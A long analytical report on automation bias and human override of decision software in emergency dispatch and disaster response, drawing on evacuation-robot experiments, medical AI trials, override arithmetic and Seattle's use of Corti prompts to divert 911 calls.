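Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) simulated an emergency in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led each volunteer to a conference room. For half of the 26 participants in the main experiment, the robot performed badly on the way, such as by entering the wrong room and going round in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, and all 26 followed it instead of leaving by the marked doorway they had come in through.

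Only 13 of the participants had seen the robot fail. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, there is about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 13 would refuse. It is also not clear that following the robot was a mistake, because there was smoke in the hallway they had come through. The main experiment therefore shows that people followed a robot they had seen fail, but not that they would follow plainly bad directions.

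Follow-up tests gave limited evidence that people will follow a robot even when they have reason to doubt it. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the team recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, which leaves at most 16 for all the follow-up tests combined. Some followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken, and some still followed its directions when it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers found that people stopped following the robot only when it made errors during the emergency itself.

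The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. They also considered that the volunteers might have sensed no real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought that following it was part of the experiment. If the volunteers were being polite, the experiment is weaker evidence about dispatchers, who don't follow software for that reason.

A later virtual experiment gave different results. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), reports how many remote participants followed a robot that led them to an exit, or a series of robots that pointed the way:

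| | One robot led the way | Several robots pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

When one robot led, fewer people followed it if it had made an earlier mistake (a drop of 15 points) or if a crowd opposed it (a drop of 30 points). If the same holds in a control room, a colleague who disagrees may do more than the memory of past errors to keep a dispatcher from accepting a wrong recommendation. But the participants were watching smoke on a screen at home and knew they were safe, and Wagner reports mixed results from his group's attempts to confirm virtual findings with physical robots.

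### Evidence for the proposed causes

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that accepting advice saves effort. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes aviation researchers who found that automated cues seemed to make people less likely to look for other information. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check. Sánchez suggests this is why AI helps with some medical tasks more than others. A doctor can quickly inspect a marked spot on an image, but checking a diagnosis means repeating much of the reasoning. This idea is untested, but many recommended deployments are similarly hard to check. A dispatcher would have to add up the waiting times for the other five plans to check that the three boats are going to the right places.

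A record of past success probably contributes. According to Challen and colleagues, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. The point about several tasks also supports divided attention as a cause, although their paper analyzes earlier work rather than reporting an experiment. Dratsch and colleagues began with 10 correct suggestions to build trust, but they had no comparison group that started without them, so their results don't show how much those suggestions mattered. In the smoke-filled building, even a poor record made no visible difference.

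Users may also misjudge how accurate a system has been. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. The evaluation found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could not work out these error rates from their own experience because they saw one patient at a time.

People may accept wrong recommendations because they defer to any adviser that seems knowledgeable. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Kern and colleagues write that hierarchy and shared norms affect which actions emergency crews consider appropriate, so a recommendation endorsed by a senior officer may be especially hard to question. Wagner recommends that evacuation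 robots look and act authoritative, with beacon lights and firm commands, so that people leave the building. This would save lives when the robot is right, but it would also strengthen the over-trust that he warns about.

Fear of blame is the explanation with the least support. A dispatcher who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong has to explain why, while one who followed it can say the software recommended it. This is plausible, but none of these experiments varied the threat of blame. Fear of blame can't be the whole explanation, because radiologists and physicians followed wrong advice even when no patient could be harmed. It could still make the problem worse in a real control room.

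### What is known about time pressure

van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, reports that recent reviews found automation bias to be more common under time pressure, including among experienced practitioners. This is a second-hand summary, and the experiments described above did not isolate the effect. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far more than a dispatcher has. The evacuation put everyone under pressure, with no calm group for comparison. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Pressure could explain the difference, but so could the presence of a physical robot.

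Time pressure might also make people ignore recommendations. A dispatcher listening to a frightened caller may not read a live prompt at all. Pressure probably makes people check less in general, so they keep whichever judgement comes first, the software's or their own. An experiment could test this by showing the same wrong recommendation early in some calls and late in others. The nearest medical study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, gave physicians suggestions while they were still questioning a simulated patient, and found signs of over-reliance.

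### When people reject good advice

People also underuse software that is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

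Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite research by Dietvorst and others in which people relied less on algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In their own online experiment, 260 people chose job applicants using scores they could change. Participants who received scores biased against some applicants changed more scores, yet about 60% said they had not noticed a bias, so people can become wary without knowing what is wrong.

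People may also accept advice selectively. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe an earlier study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants relied more on an algorithm's negative judgement when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The study found no general automation bias. In a dispatch centre, staff who believe that people in one district call ambulances needlessly might accept a low score for a caller there but question the same score for a caller elsewhere.

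Dispatchers could become too suspicious of cardiac-arrest alerts and too trusting of ambulance recommendations, even if both come from the same software. A false alert becomes obvious when the crew finds the patient sitting up, and after several of these, dispatchers learn to discount the alerts. A poor choice of ambulance often goes unnoticed because nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out.

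### From hospitals to command posts

The experiments with planted errors tested radiologists and physicians, and the evacuations tested members of the public. None of them tested dispatchers, fire officers or emergency managers. The Copenhagen and Swedish trials tested dispatchers, but neither included planted wrong recommendations.

The Swedish trial of risk scores allows a rough estimate of how dispatchers respond to wrong advice. In every 100 choices with the advice visible, about 28 recommendations were wrong, judged by the patients' vital signs. Dispatchers rejected about 19 recommendations and would have made about four more correct choices if they had accepted every one. This implies that they rejected 11 or 12 right recommendations and seven or eight wrong ones. They therefore followed almost three-quarters of the wrong recommendations and about 84% of the right ones.

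This calculation assumes that every choice was between two patients, one sicker than the other. Dispatchers would have chosen some of the same patients without advice, so the result doesn't measure automation bias alone. But it suggests that in routine work with low-priority patients, dispatchers were only slightly more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice.

Clinicians in ordinary hospital care also sometimes follow wrong advice, even though doing so can harm patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

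The harm from accepting wrong recommendations depends on how often the software makes them. Suppose dispatchers choose well in 75% of cases without the software, 80% when it is right and 20% when it is wrong. The last two figures resemble those of the inexperienced radiologists. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, dispatchers choose well in 78.8% of cases, so the software helps. If 30% are wrong, they choose well in only 62%. The software does more harm than good once more than one recommendation in 12 is wrong.

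A system could stay below that limit for years of routine work and then exceed it on the night of a flood because of distribution shift. Staff would still trust it because of their experience on ordinary nights. This makes disasters a particular concern, but the calculation assumes that dispatchers keep following advice at the same rate. If the errors are obvious, such as sending a fire engine into deep water, dispatchers may stop following the advice within minutes.

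An incident commander also usually has other officers nearby who may object to a wrong recommendation, whereas the radiologists and physicians in the experiments worked on their cases alone. In 1992, London's ambulance staff were better at catching the software's errors before managers separated them, although managers changed several other things on the same day.

Wagner argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency, and the same caution applies to command posts. Automation bias has appeared in several kinds of work and among experts, so incident commanders are probably susceptible too, though the size of the effect could be quite different for them. The EMERDEC project, which Kern and colleagues describe, studies emergency decisions in virtual-reality exercises while recording participants' gaze and heart rate. Researchers could measure automation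 bias in similar exercises by giving some officers a wrong recommendation.

### Remedies aimed at the user's judgement

Studies of explanations for AI advice have had conflicting results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists received advice from GPT-4, some of it wrong. Some saw one diagnosis with little or no reasoning, others saw five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and others saw one diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale. Those who saw the step-by-step rationale performed best, according to the summary *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*.

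Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that explanations made people in a simulated evacuation more likely to follow a robot when the crowd went another way. Following the robot helps only if it is right, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

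These findings are compatible if explanations help mainly when people can check them. A radiologist can compare a rationale with the image. A dispatcher can check a wind reading and the time it was taken, but can't quickly check a claim that a district is "high risk".

The best result for confidence displays comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with errors planted in the recommendations for three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

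The physicians saw all of these cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The case ratings were averages from three other language models, which may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. The red and orange marks in the Swedish dispatch trial made almost no difference, so the meaning of a colour needs to be obvious, or dispatchers need training in it.

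Deciding before seeing the advice would give people their own judgement to compare with it. Sánchez includes this step in a framework for good reliance on AI, but does not present it as a remedy tested in trials. People who have already committed to an answer may also dismiss correct advice. On a cardiac-arrest call, holding back an alert even briefly could delay treatment. The approach seems better suited to decisions that can wait a few minutes, such as whether to evacuate a care home.

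The evidence on training is discouraging but incomplete. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all taken a course on language models, and planted errors still misled them. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm. The course was also general, rather than practice on a particular system's typical mistakes. A dispatch centre could run exercises with planted errors, such as an outdated boat position, and measure whether staff catch more of them a month later. The exercises would also need correct recommendations, to check that staff do not start rejecting those.

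An explanation or a confidence rating can't help a dispatcher who forgets the care home, because there is no recommendation to attach it to. It might help if dispatchers listed the urgent calls before looking at the software's list, since they would probably include 30 people in a flooding building. The screen could also show every open call without a recommendation, oldest first. The care home's call, which came in at 02:02, would be at the top.

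## How human override works and when it fails

Suppose the software has just proposed sending Boats 1 and 2 to the mill, but the dispatcher in the flooded county sees the care home's call at the top of the screen and wants to send Boat 1 there instead. Doing so would be an override, a human decision that replaces or blocks the system's recommendation. Whether the dispatcher can do this in time depends on what the software does before the dispatcher acts.

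### Four ways to turn a recommendation into an order

| Arrangement | What the dispatcher sees | Time to act | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The proposed boats, next to the open calls | The software sets no limit | No boat leaves |
| Action after confirmation | A finished order and a button to approve it | The software sets no limit | The order waits and no boat leaves |
| Action unless someone objects | The order and a countdown | Perhaps ten seconds | Both boats leave for the mill |
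| Automatic action with later review | A notice that the boats have left | None before they leave | The boats carry on until someone recalls them |

When software only advises, the dispatcher gives the order, so rejecting the advice takes little more work than following it. Copenhagen's dispatch software, for example, suggests a default response once the dispatcher has chosen a category and a priority, according to *Why and when citizens call for emergency help*.

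Approving an order the software has already prepared is easier than changing it, but a centre can make staff form a judgement first. According to *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre*, staff in Geneva cannot send an ambulance until they have entered a symptom and a priority in the software. A hurried dispatcher can still enter the first symptom that comes to mind.

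A ten-second countdown is too short for a busy dispatcher to check anything, and a longer one delays every crew, even when the software's recommendation is correct.

Once the system has sent boats automatically, the dispatcher can only recall them, and a boat that has travelled for four minutes needs another four to get back. A later review can show that the rules ignore care homes, which helps in the next flood. Automatic action therefore suits steps that are easy to undo, such as telling a crew to get ready, much better than it suits sending the county's last boat.

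Requiring confirmation can also delay help to a caller when the system's order is correct. A centre can set different rules for different orders. It could alert the nearest crew to a cardiac arrest automatically but require confirmation before any order that leaves a district without cover.

### What a dispatcher needs in order to disagree

Time is often short outside dispatch centres too. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies government algorithms, as saying that human overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review.

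The dispatcher also needs information that doesn't come from the software. If both rely on the same 20-minute-old boat position, the dispatcher will probably miss the software's mistake, but a crew reporting by radio could reveal it. In London in 1992, managers cut back voice contact with crews on the same day they made staff depend on the software's records.

Many dispatchers lack the authority to override the software's recommendation. In the Medical Priority Dispatch System software, Braunschweiger explains in *Green vs. Yellow*, the code that fits the caller's answers is highlighted in green, and the software lets a dispatcher choose a yellow code instead to raise the level of response. When he asks dispatchers in his training classes whether their agencies allow this, they invariably say no. Many agencies adopted the software partly to take subjectivity out of the decision.

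Braunschweiger thinks they should reconsider. In his example, a patient reports a mild headache, which gets an A code, but says he has a condition that makes him lose consciousness quickly when his head hurts. The patient needs a C response, but the code doesn't capture his condition. Braunschweiger would limit overrides to dispatchers who know the local crews and what they can do. The dispatcher would have to record a reason, and the centre's quality unit would review the call.

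These safeguards make overriding a recommendation more work than accepting it, and only dispatchers who override face a review. A tired dispatcher may accept a doubtful code to avoid filling in the form. A centre could reduce this pressure by reviewing as many accepted recommendations as rejected ones, and by not punishing a reasonable override that turns out badly.

### When overrides do more harm than good

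An override can correct wrong advice or spoil right advice. If dispatchers receive N recommendations, the net number of corrections is:

net corrections = N[(1 − a)d − af]

Here a is the system's accuracy, d is the share of wrong advice that dispatchers override, and f is the share of correct advice that they override. The formula assumes that overriding wrong advice always leads to the correct decision, that overriding correct advice always leads to a wrong one, and that all errors are equally harmful.

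Suppose dispatchers override 60% of wrong advice and 5% of right advice. For 1,000 recommendations, the results are:

| Accuracy | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice spoiled | Net corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 18 | 48.5 | about −30 |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| 60% | 240 | 30 | +210 |

These dispatchers are 12 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice, but their overrides still do more harm than good when the system is 97% accurate, because so little of its advice is wrong. Overrides help on balance only when the system's accuracy is below d ÷ (d + f), where d is the share of wrong advice that dispatchers override and f is the share of right advice that they override. That threshold is about 92% here.

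A manager who has seen 97% accuracy for years could therefore have good reason to discourage overrides. In an unfamiliar flood, accuracy might fall to 60%, and preventing overrides would then lose 210 net corrections in every 1,000 recommendations. Dispatchers would probably catch a smaller share of the errors with less time. But if they still overrode only 5% of right advice, their overrides would help as long as they caught more than 7.5% of the wrong advice.

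The assumptions matter as much as the accuracy. If only two-thirds of the overrides of wrong advice led to a good decision, the result at 90% accuracy would drop from +15 to −5. Taking into account how much harm each error does can shift the result in favor of overrides. Suppose every wrong recommendation sends too little help, and every mistaken override sends an ambulance that nobody needs. If the first error is ten times as bad as the second, then at 97% accuracy the overrides prevent 180 units of harm and cause 48.5, so the manager should allow them.

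In the Swedish trial of risk scores, dispatchers overrode an estimated 27% of wrong recommendations and 16% of right ones. At those rates, overrides help only if fewer than about 63% of recommendations are right, and in the trial about 72% were. "Override" is a loose term here, since dispatchers were choosing between two patients and may not have thought of themselves as rejecting a recommendation.

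Few centres could fill in the formula for their own work. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, rates the evidence on dispatching accuracy as low or very low. Only two of the 18 articles it reviewed reported every measure of accuracy along with how often patients got too much or too little help. Accuracy also varies with the type of call. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* compares the priorities that Finnish dispatchers and ambulance crews gave to 6,416 deployments. The two groups agreed in 72% of cases overall, 92% of cardiac arrests and 12% of calls about unspecific symptoms. These figures measure the dispatchers' priorities, so they can't serve as a value for *a*, but they suggest that a centre should set separate override rules for different kinds of call.

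### Dispatchers who raised the protocol's code

Braunschweiger expects overrides to be rare because the protocol is so accurate, and he cites a 2007 study by Clawson and colleagues. They examined a year of calls to the London Ambulance Service to see whether dispatchers who raised a code had noticed something the questions missed. If so, crews should have found these patients sicker than patients whose dispatchers accepted the original code.

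Clawson and colleagues compared calls that dispatchers raised from level C to level D with calls that stayed at C, and calls raised from D to E with calls that stayed at D. For each group, they counted the patients in cardiac arrest and those the crew judged ill enough for an urgent journey to hospital. They found no significant difference. For calls raised from C to D, the odds of an urgent journey were 0.89 times those for calls that stayed at C. They concluded that the study contradicts the belief that dispatchers can tell when a patient needs more help than the protocol indicates.

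The conclusion is too strong for the data. The 95% interval around the 0.89 runs from 0.34 to 2.33, so the patients with raised codes could have had more than twice the odds of an urgent journey. For cardiac arrest, the interval runs from 0 to 41. Intervals this wide mean there were too few overrides or arrests to draw a firm conclusion. Clawson also created the Medical Priority Dispatch System, so he had an interest in the result.

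Still, the study doesn't support the idea that dispatchers' hunches are reliable. If dispatchers override right and wrong advice at the same rate, the formula shows that overrides do more harm than good whenever the system is right more than half the time. But raising a code can only send more help, and the study didn't weigh needless ambulances against missed emergencies. It covered everyday medical calls and a fixed protocol, so it provides little evidence about overriding bad advice in a flood.

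### Rejecting a planner's instructions in a disaster game

*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) describes a study of overrides in a simulated disaster. Volunteers with phones ran around a university campus, rescuing imaginary victims, animals and dangerous materials from a spreading radioactive cloud. Each rescue needed two people with the right roles, such as a soldier and a transporter. Coordinators at a headquarters could see the whole cloud, while the volunteers saw only the radiation level where they stood. Planning software worked out who should team up and what they should rescue.

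In the first trial, which had 16 participants, the software sent its instructions straight to the players, who could accept or reject them. The coordinators could intervene only by text message. Players accepted 24 of the 51 instructions, rejected 11 and didn't respond to the other 16. Ten of the 11 rejected instructions would have interrupted a task. Players followed 91% of the instructions that gave an existing team its next job, but only one of the 17 that told them to join someone far away.

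The software counted distances but not the trouble of leaving a partner and finding a stranger, so the players' objections contained information it lacked. After a rejection, however, the software made a new plan for everyone, and teams elsewhere got new orders without knowing why. *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*, by Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues, calls it inefficient simply to plan again after each rejection. The software in the game worked out alternatives for possible rejections in advance, which made it faster but did not reduce the number of changed orders.

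The coordinators had even less influence than the players. They sent 16 instructions about tasks and teams, and players followed five. Players often missed or ignored these texts, which competed with the software's orders for their attention.

For the second trial, the researchers gave the coordinators a screen where they could approve, edit or cancel each order before it went out. The coordinators approved 34 of the software's 45 proposals unchanged. Players accepted 30 of the 39 orders they received and completed 28, compared with 21 of 51 in the first trial. Fischer and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but warn that changes to the screens and differences between the groups could explain the results. Their test also treated each order as independent, although the same players received many of the orders and each trial had only two sessions.

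Players rescued about 72% of the targets in the first trial and 70% in the second. Confirmation led to fewer orders that were not carried out, but it did not increase the share of targets rescued. Even this comparison is uncertain because the second trial had more targets.

Two overrides in the second trial had very different results. In one, the software proposed reassigning a pair of players because they had not pressed "accept" for their current job. A coordinator saw on the map that they were already on their way and kept the assignment. In the other, a coordinator called the plan "stupid" and replaced three of its targets with ones close to the cloud. Players completed only one of the three new assignments, and two players "died".

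In the first case, the coordinator knew something that the software didn't. In the second, the coordinator overruled the software about the cloud, even though the software had a model to predict it. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the software could give feedback on a person's plan before it is sent, for example by simulating the result. They also saw coordinators quickly approve, without discussion, some plans that split up teams unnecessarily, so requiring confirmation did not remove automation bias.

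These trials resembled a real disaster more closely than the trials in dispatch centres did, because teams had to share scarce people while a simulated danger spread. But the first trial's players were mostly students, and nobody was in real danger.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many policies allow a government to use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 of these policies and argues that they can make matters worse. He argues that people can't provide the oversight the policies require, because the evidence suggests they are poor at telling an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice. Adding an overseer therefore leaves most of the algorithm's flaws in place. The policy still makes the system look safe, so an agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise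 have had to defend. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the operator who failed to stop it.

Green would require an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that there is evidence the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this case before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Seattle's fire department uses software that prompts dispatchers to send some 911 callers to a nurse line. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that the fire chief assured the city council that dispatchers make the final decision, but acknowledged that the department was not tracking those calls. The prompts may be good, but the department can't tell whether dispatchers accept the right ones without knowing what happened to the callers, so the chief's assurance is worth little.

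One reply to Green is that people sometimes catch errors, as in a study he cites of child-welfare staff who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Another is that, under the formula, an overseer who misses most errors can still be worth having if the system is wrong often enough. Green could accept both points, because he asks for evidence of how well oversight works and doesn't claim that it never works.

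Green has more difficulty answering the objection that the evidence takes years to collect. The Swedish trial ran for almost four years, and its main result was still fragile. If every centre had to wait for such a trial, callers would go without tools that might have helped them. Public approval also comes before adoption, when nobody can foresee every flood, so someone in the control room still has to be able to stop a boat. Green's argument therefore seems strongest against agencies that point to a human overseer but measure nothing.

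### Logs that show whether overrides help

To estimate d and f, a centre needs a log that records, for each recommendation, the facts the software used, what it proposed, what the dispatcher did and when, the reason for any override, and what the crew found. The Medical Priority Dispatch System marks an override with a zero at the end of the code, as in 10-C-0, which makes these calls easy to find. The log must also include accepted recommendations, because without them the centre can't calculate what share of wrong recommendations dispatchers accepted.

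The log should also distinguish acceptance from silence. In the first trial of the disaster game, players completed six of the software's assignments even though at least one of the two players involved had not pressed "accept". Counting silence as rejection would have misclassified these six, while counting it as agreement would have misclassified many others.

*A Disaster Response System Based on Human-Agent Collectives* (Ramchurn et al., 2016) describes a system that tracks where its information came from, so that people can hold it to account. Such a record could show whether a dispatcher overrode the software because of a new radio message or only a hunch.

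Even a complete log can't show what would have happened if the dispatcher had chosen differently. A reviewer can fairly judge a priority code by what the crew found, but would have to estimate how long each group could have waited to judge the choice between the mill and the care home.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Because accuracy can fall within hours, a centre needs stop conditions, which are rules for when staff should stop relying on the software. For example, staff could stop accepting the boats the software proposes for the west bank once the boats' recorded positions are more than ten minutes old.

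Another condition could use spot checks: a supervisor checks 20 recommendations and suspends automatic orders if five or more are wrong. If errors are independent, this rule would suspend a system that is 97% accurate in only about one of every 4,000 checks, and a system that is 60% accurate in about 95% of them. In a real flood the errors would probably cluster, because one failed radio mast can spoil every recommendation for the west bank. In that case, it may be enough to stop using the software there.

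At 02:20 the supervisor can check whether each boat is where the software shows it and whether an urgent call has no boat, but can't know which deployments will turn out well. The centre could also stop automatic action without switching everything off. It could first require staff to confirm each action, then use the software only for advice, while the software continues to record calls.

Somebody on duty must have the power to switch to manual procedures. Pseftis argues in *When a cyberattack becomes a public safety incident* that police chiefs and sheriffs may have to do this before anyone knows whether the cause is an attack, a broken machine or a fault at the vendor. The chief may be asleep during a night shift. One sheriff's manual, *Dispatch Center CAD System Failure Procedures* (2019), gives the supervisor's role to the most senior dispatcher present when the supervisor is absent.

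Under the manual, dispatchers first check other workstations. If the whole system has failed, they immediately switch to paper call cards and notepads, then notify the people on a list. The manual defines a failure as being unable to process and dispatch calls, or as the apparent loss of mobile terminals across all agencies, so software that is still running but giving bad advice would not count as a failure.

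### Working without the software

The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department had to fall back on manual dispatch in early 2025. Its computer-aided dispatch system was 38 years old, and a date fault had stopped staff from logging on on New Year's Eve. According to Police1, the department had a temporary fix working three days later, but the system crashed again just over a month after the first failure. Patrol car computers became unusable, and deputies handled calls by radio until the system was back, by 9 p.m. that day. CBS News' *911 calls rerouted to LA County Sheriff's stations after system outage* reports that 911 operators wrote notes by hand and relayed the information by radio or phone.

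Deputies could still respond to calls, though they couldn't check number plates or people's backgrounds from their cars. The fallback worked partly because the 911 lines had not failed. Neither report gives response times, so it is unclear how much the outage delayed help. The temporary fix had come just before the Palisades and Eaton fires. If the second crash had happened during the fires, operators would have been writing notes by hand.

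Working on paper is much less useful if the phones fail too. CBS News' *Oakland 911 system goes down, calls rerouted to Alameda County* reports that Oakland's police lost their dispatch software, phone lines and internet at about 8:30 p.m. one night in October 2026. The city's 911 calls went to the county sheriff's office from about 9:45. Police dispatchers moved to other centres, and officers responded only to the most urgent calls. A fallback plan therefore needs another building and an agreement with a neighbouring agency, which may itself be short of staff in a regional flood.

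Some centres have a backup dispatch system. When a routine software update went wrong in January 2024, four centres in and around Portland, Oregon, used their backup until the next day. Clackamas County's *Local CAD system service for 9-1-1 dispatchers restored* (2024) says there was no impact on the public. A backup system is easier for staff than paper, but it could also fail if it receives the same faulty update at the same time.

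Returning to the software takes care too. After a ransomware attack in 2023, Dallas checked about 1,900 police and fire devices linked to its dispatch system before putting them back into service, Pseftis reports. A centre also has to enter the calls and movements that staff recorded on paper, or the software will recommend vehicles based on positions that are hours old.

Manual work also depends on skills that dispatchers can lose when they rely on software. Ramos suggests that dispatchers may become supervisors who step in on complex or high-risk calls while AI manages the routine ones. They would then make the hardest decisions with less everyday practice. Overriding the software requires the same skills, because a dispatcher who can no longer choose a boat unaided can't judge whether the software's recommendation is good.

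Regular drills could help. Dispatchers in Pima County, Arizona, are trained to track deputies on a paper log and callers on cards, and they take periodic refreshers. A drill should also make staff choose deployments without seeing a recommendation. They could practice on last month's calls, so that no current caller has to wait, and then compare their choices with the software's.

A flood drill would need thirty calls at once, a few wrong vehicle positions and a system failure partway through. When the screens went dark, dispatchers would find that their paper log was blank. If the centre printed its open calls and vehicle positions every ten minutes, they would at least have a recent list to start from.

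## Who is responsible when a recommendation is wrong

If a recommendation turns out to be wrong, an investigator will first question the dispatcher who could have overridden it. But other people chose the software, decided when it would advise and whether anyone would check the results, and wrote the contract with the ambulance company. Seattle has been sorting out these roles in public since June 2026, when residents learned that software had been prompting dispatchers on live medical calls for two and a half years. The case concerns everyday calls, and nobody has shown that a prompt harmed a caller.

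### How the prompts came to Seattle

The Seattle Fire Department and Corti, a Danish company that sells AI for healthcare, signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the agreement described software that would analyse voices, listen for intonation and improve by training on real 911 calls. Around the same time, the department rebuilt its call-taking on Corti's software. At first, the department used Corti's AI only on completed calls, to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions.

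That same year a technology officer in the city government sent the department a memo warning that the experiment posed equity risks, which FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) summarises as bias based on accent, disability and race. She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public. According to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), these recommendations apparently led to almost no action.

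Such a bias could arise from the way the software assesses calls. Fire chief Harold Scoggins has told the city council that it responds to a caller's words, pace and tone. A stammer changes the pace of speech, and transcription software may mishear a strong accent. If it misses the word that made a call urgent, the rest may read like a minor complaint. Nobody has published evidence that Seattle's prompts are biased against any group, but the department has not published a test that would rule it out.

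In 2022 the department began transferring some callers with minor problems to a nurse line in Texas run by American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. AMR had generally faced penalties when its ambulances missed set arrival times, but that year the department changed the contract to exempt any ambulance a nurse ordered, and the city stopped tracking how long those ambulances took.

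Corti's software monitors every 911 medical call. Since December 2023, when it classifies a call as suitable for the nurse line, it has shown the dispatcher a live prompt suggesting the transfer.

### A death that came before the prompts

Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 in 2022 and was transferred to the nurse line. She then waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance, despite calling back several times. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she died without receiving care. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that AMR settled the suit in the summer of 2026.

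Hogan made her call before the department introduced the live prompts, so they can't have contributed to her death. Her case matters because the same relaxed standards still apply to callers whom the prompts steer to the nurse line.

Some accounts have confused the two. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the software contributed to at least one wrongful-death lawsuit, apparently Hogan's. An AI program generated that text, and the OECD notes that it does not represent its official views. The dates rule out the software as a cause of Hogan's death, so anyone counting harms from such entries would wrongly include it.

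### A 50% increase that was 32%

In a 2024 news release from Corti, the fire department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the company's technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In May 2026 a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32%. Corti published the wrong figure, but it came from the department's medical director, so both the company and the department had reason to check it.

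Neither figure shows whether the right people went to the nurse line. Suppose that 20 of the original 1,000 callers, or 2%, needed an ambulance at once. If the same share of the 320 additional callers need one, the 32% increase in diverted calls sends about six more people to the wrong service. If the software mostly adds doubtful cases and 10% of them need an ambulance, the same increase sends 32 more.

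The prompts may not have caused the whole increase. Scoggins told the council that the call load was rising rapidly, according to KIRO 7. A busier department might have used the nurse line more even without the prompts. The department has not published a comparison with calls on which the prompt was hidden, like the one in the Copenhagen trial.

The prompts were also meant to get dispatchers to use the nurse line more consistently, but Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened. He also said that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to turn it on for more serious calls. His claim of validation is hard to accept when the prompts had missed their stated aim and nobody had reported what happened to the callers.

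### What the department and Corti reply

The department describes its approach as conservative. Assistant chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that the dispatcher keeps "the ultimate authority" on every call and that nobody penalises dispatchers who ignore a prompt. A Corti spokesperson said that trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's protocols, and that the increase in nurse-line calls was consistent with them. The company also said it does not own Seattle's data and may not use it to train models for other customers.

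The lack of a penalty for ignoring prompts is reassuring, because a penalty would have pushed dispatchers to follow bad ones. Diverting a caller with a sprained ankle may also free an ambulance for someone in cardiac arrest. But Lombard said in May that the department had no measures to share with the public on how callers fared. The department also could not provide a detailed account of its payments to Corti, which are now about $260,000 a year.

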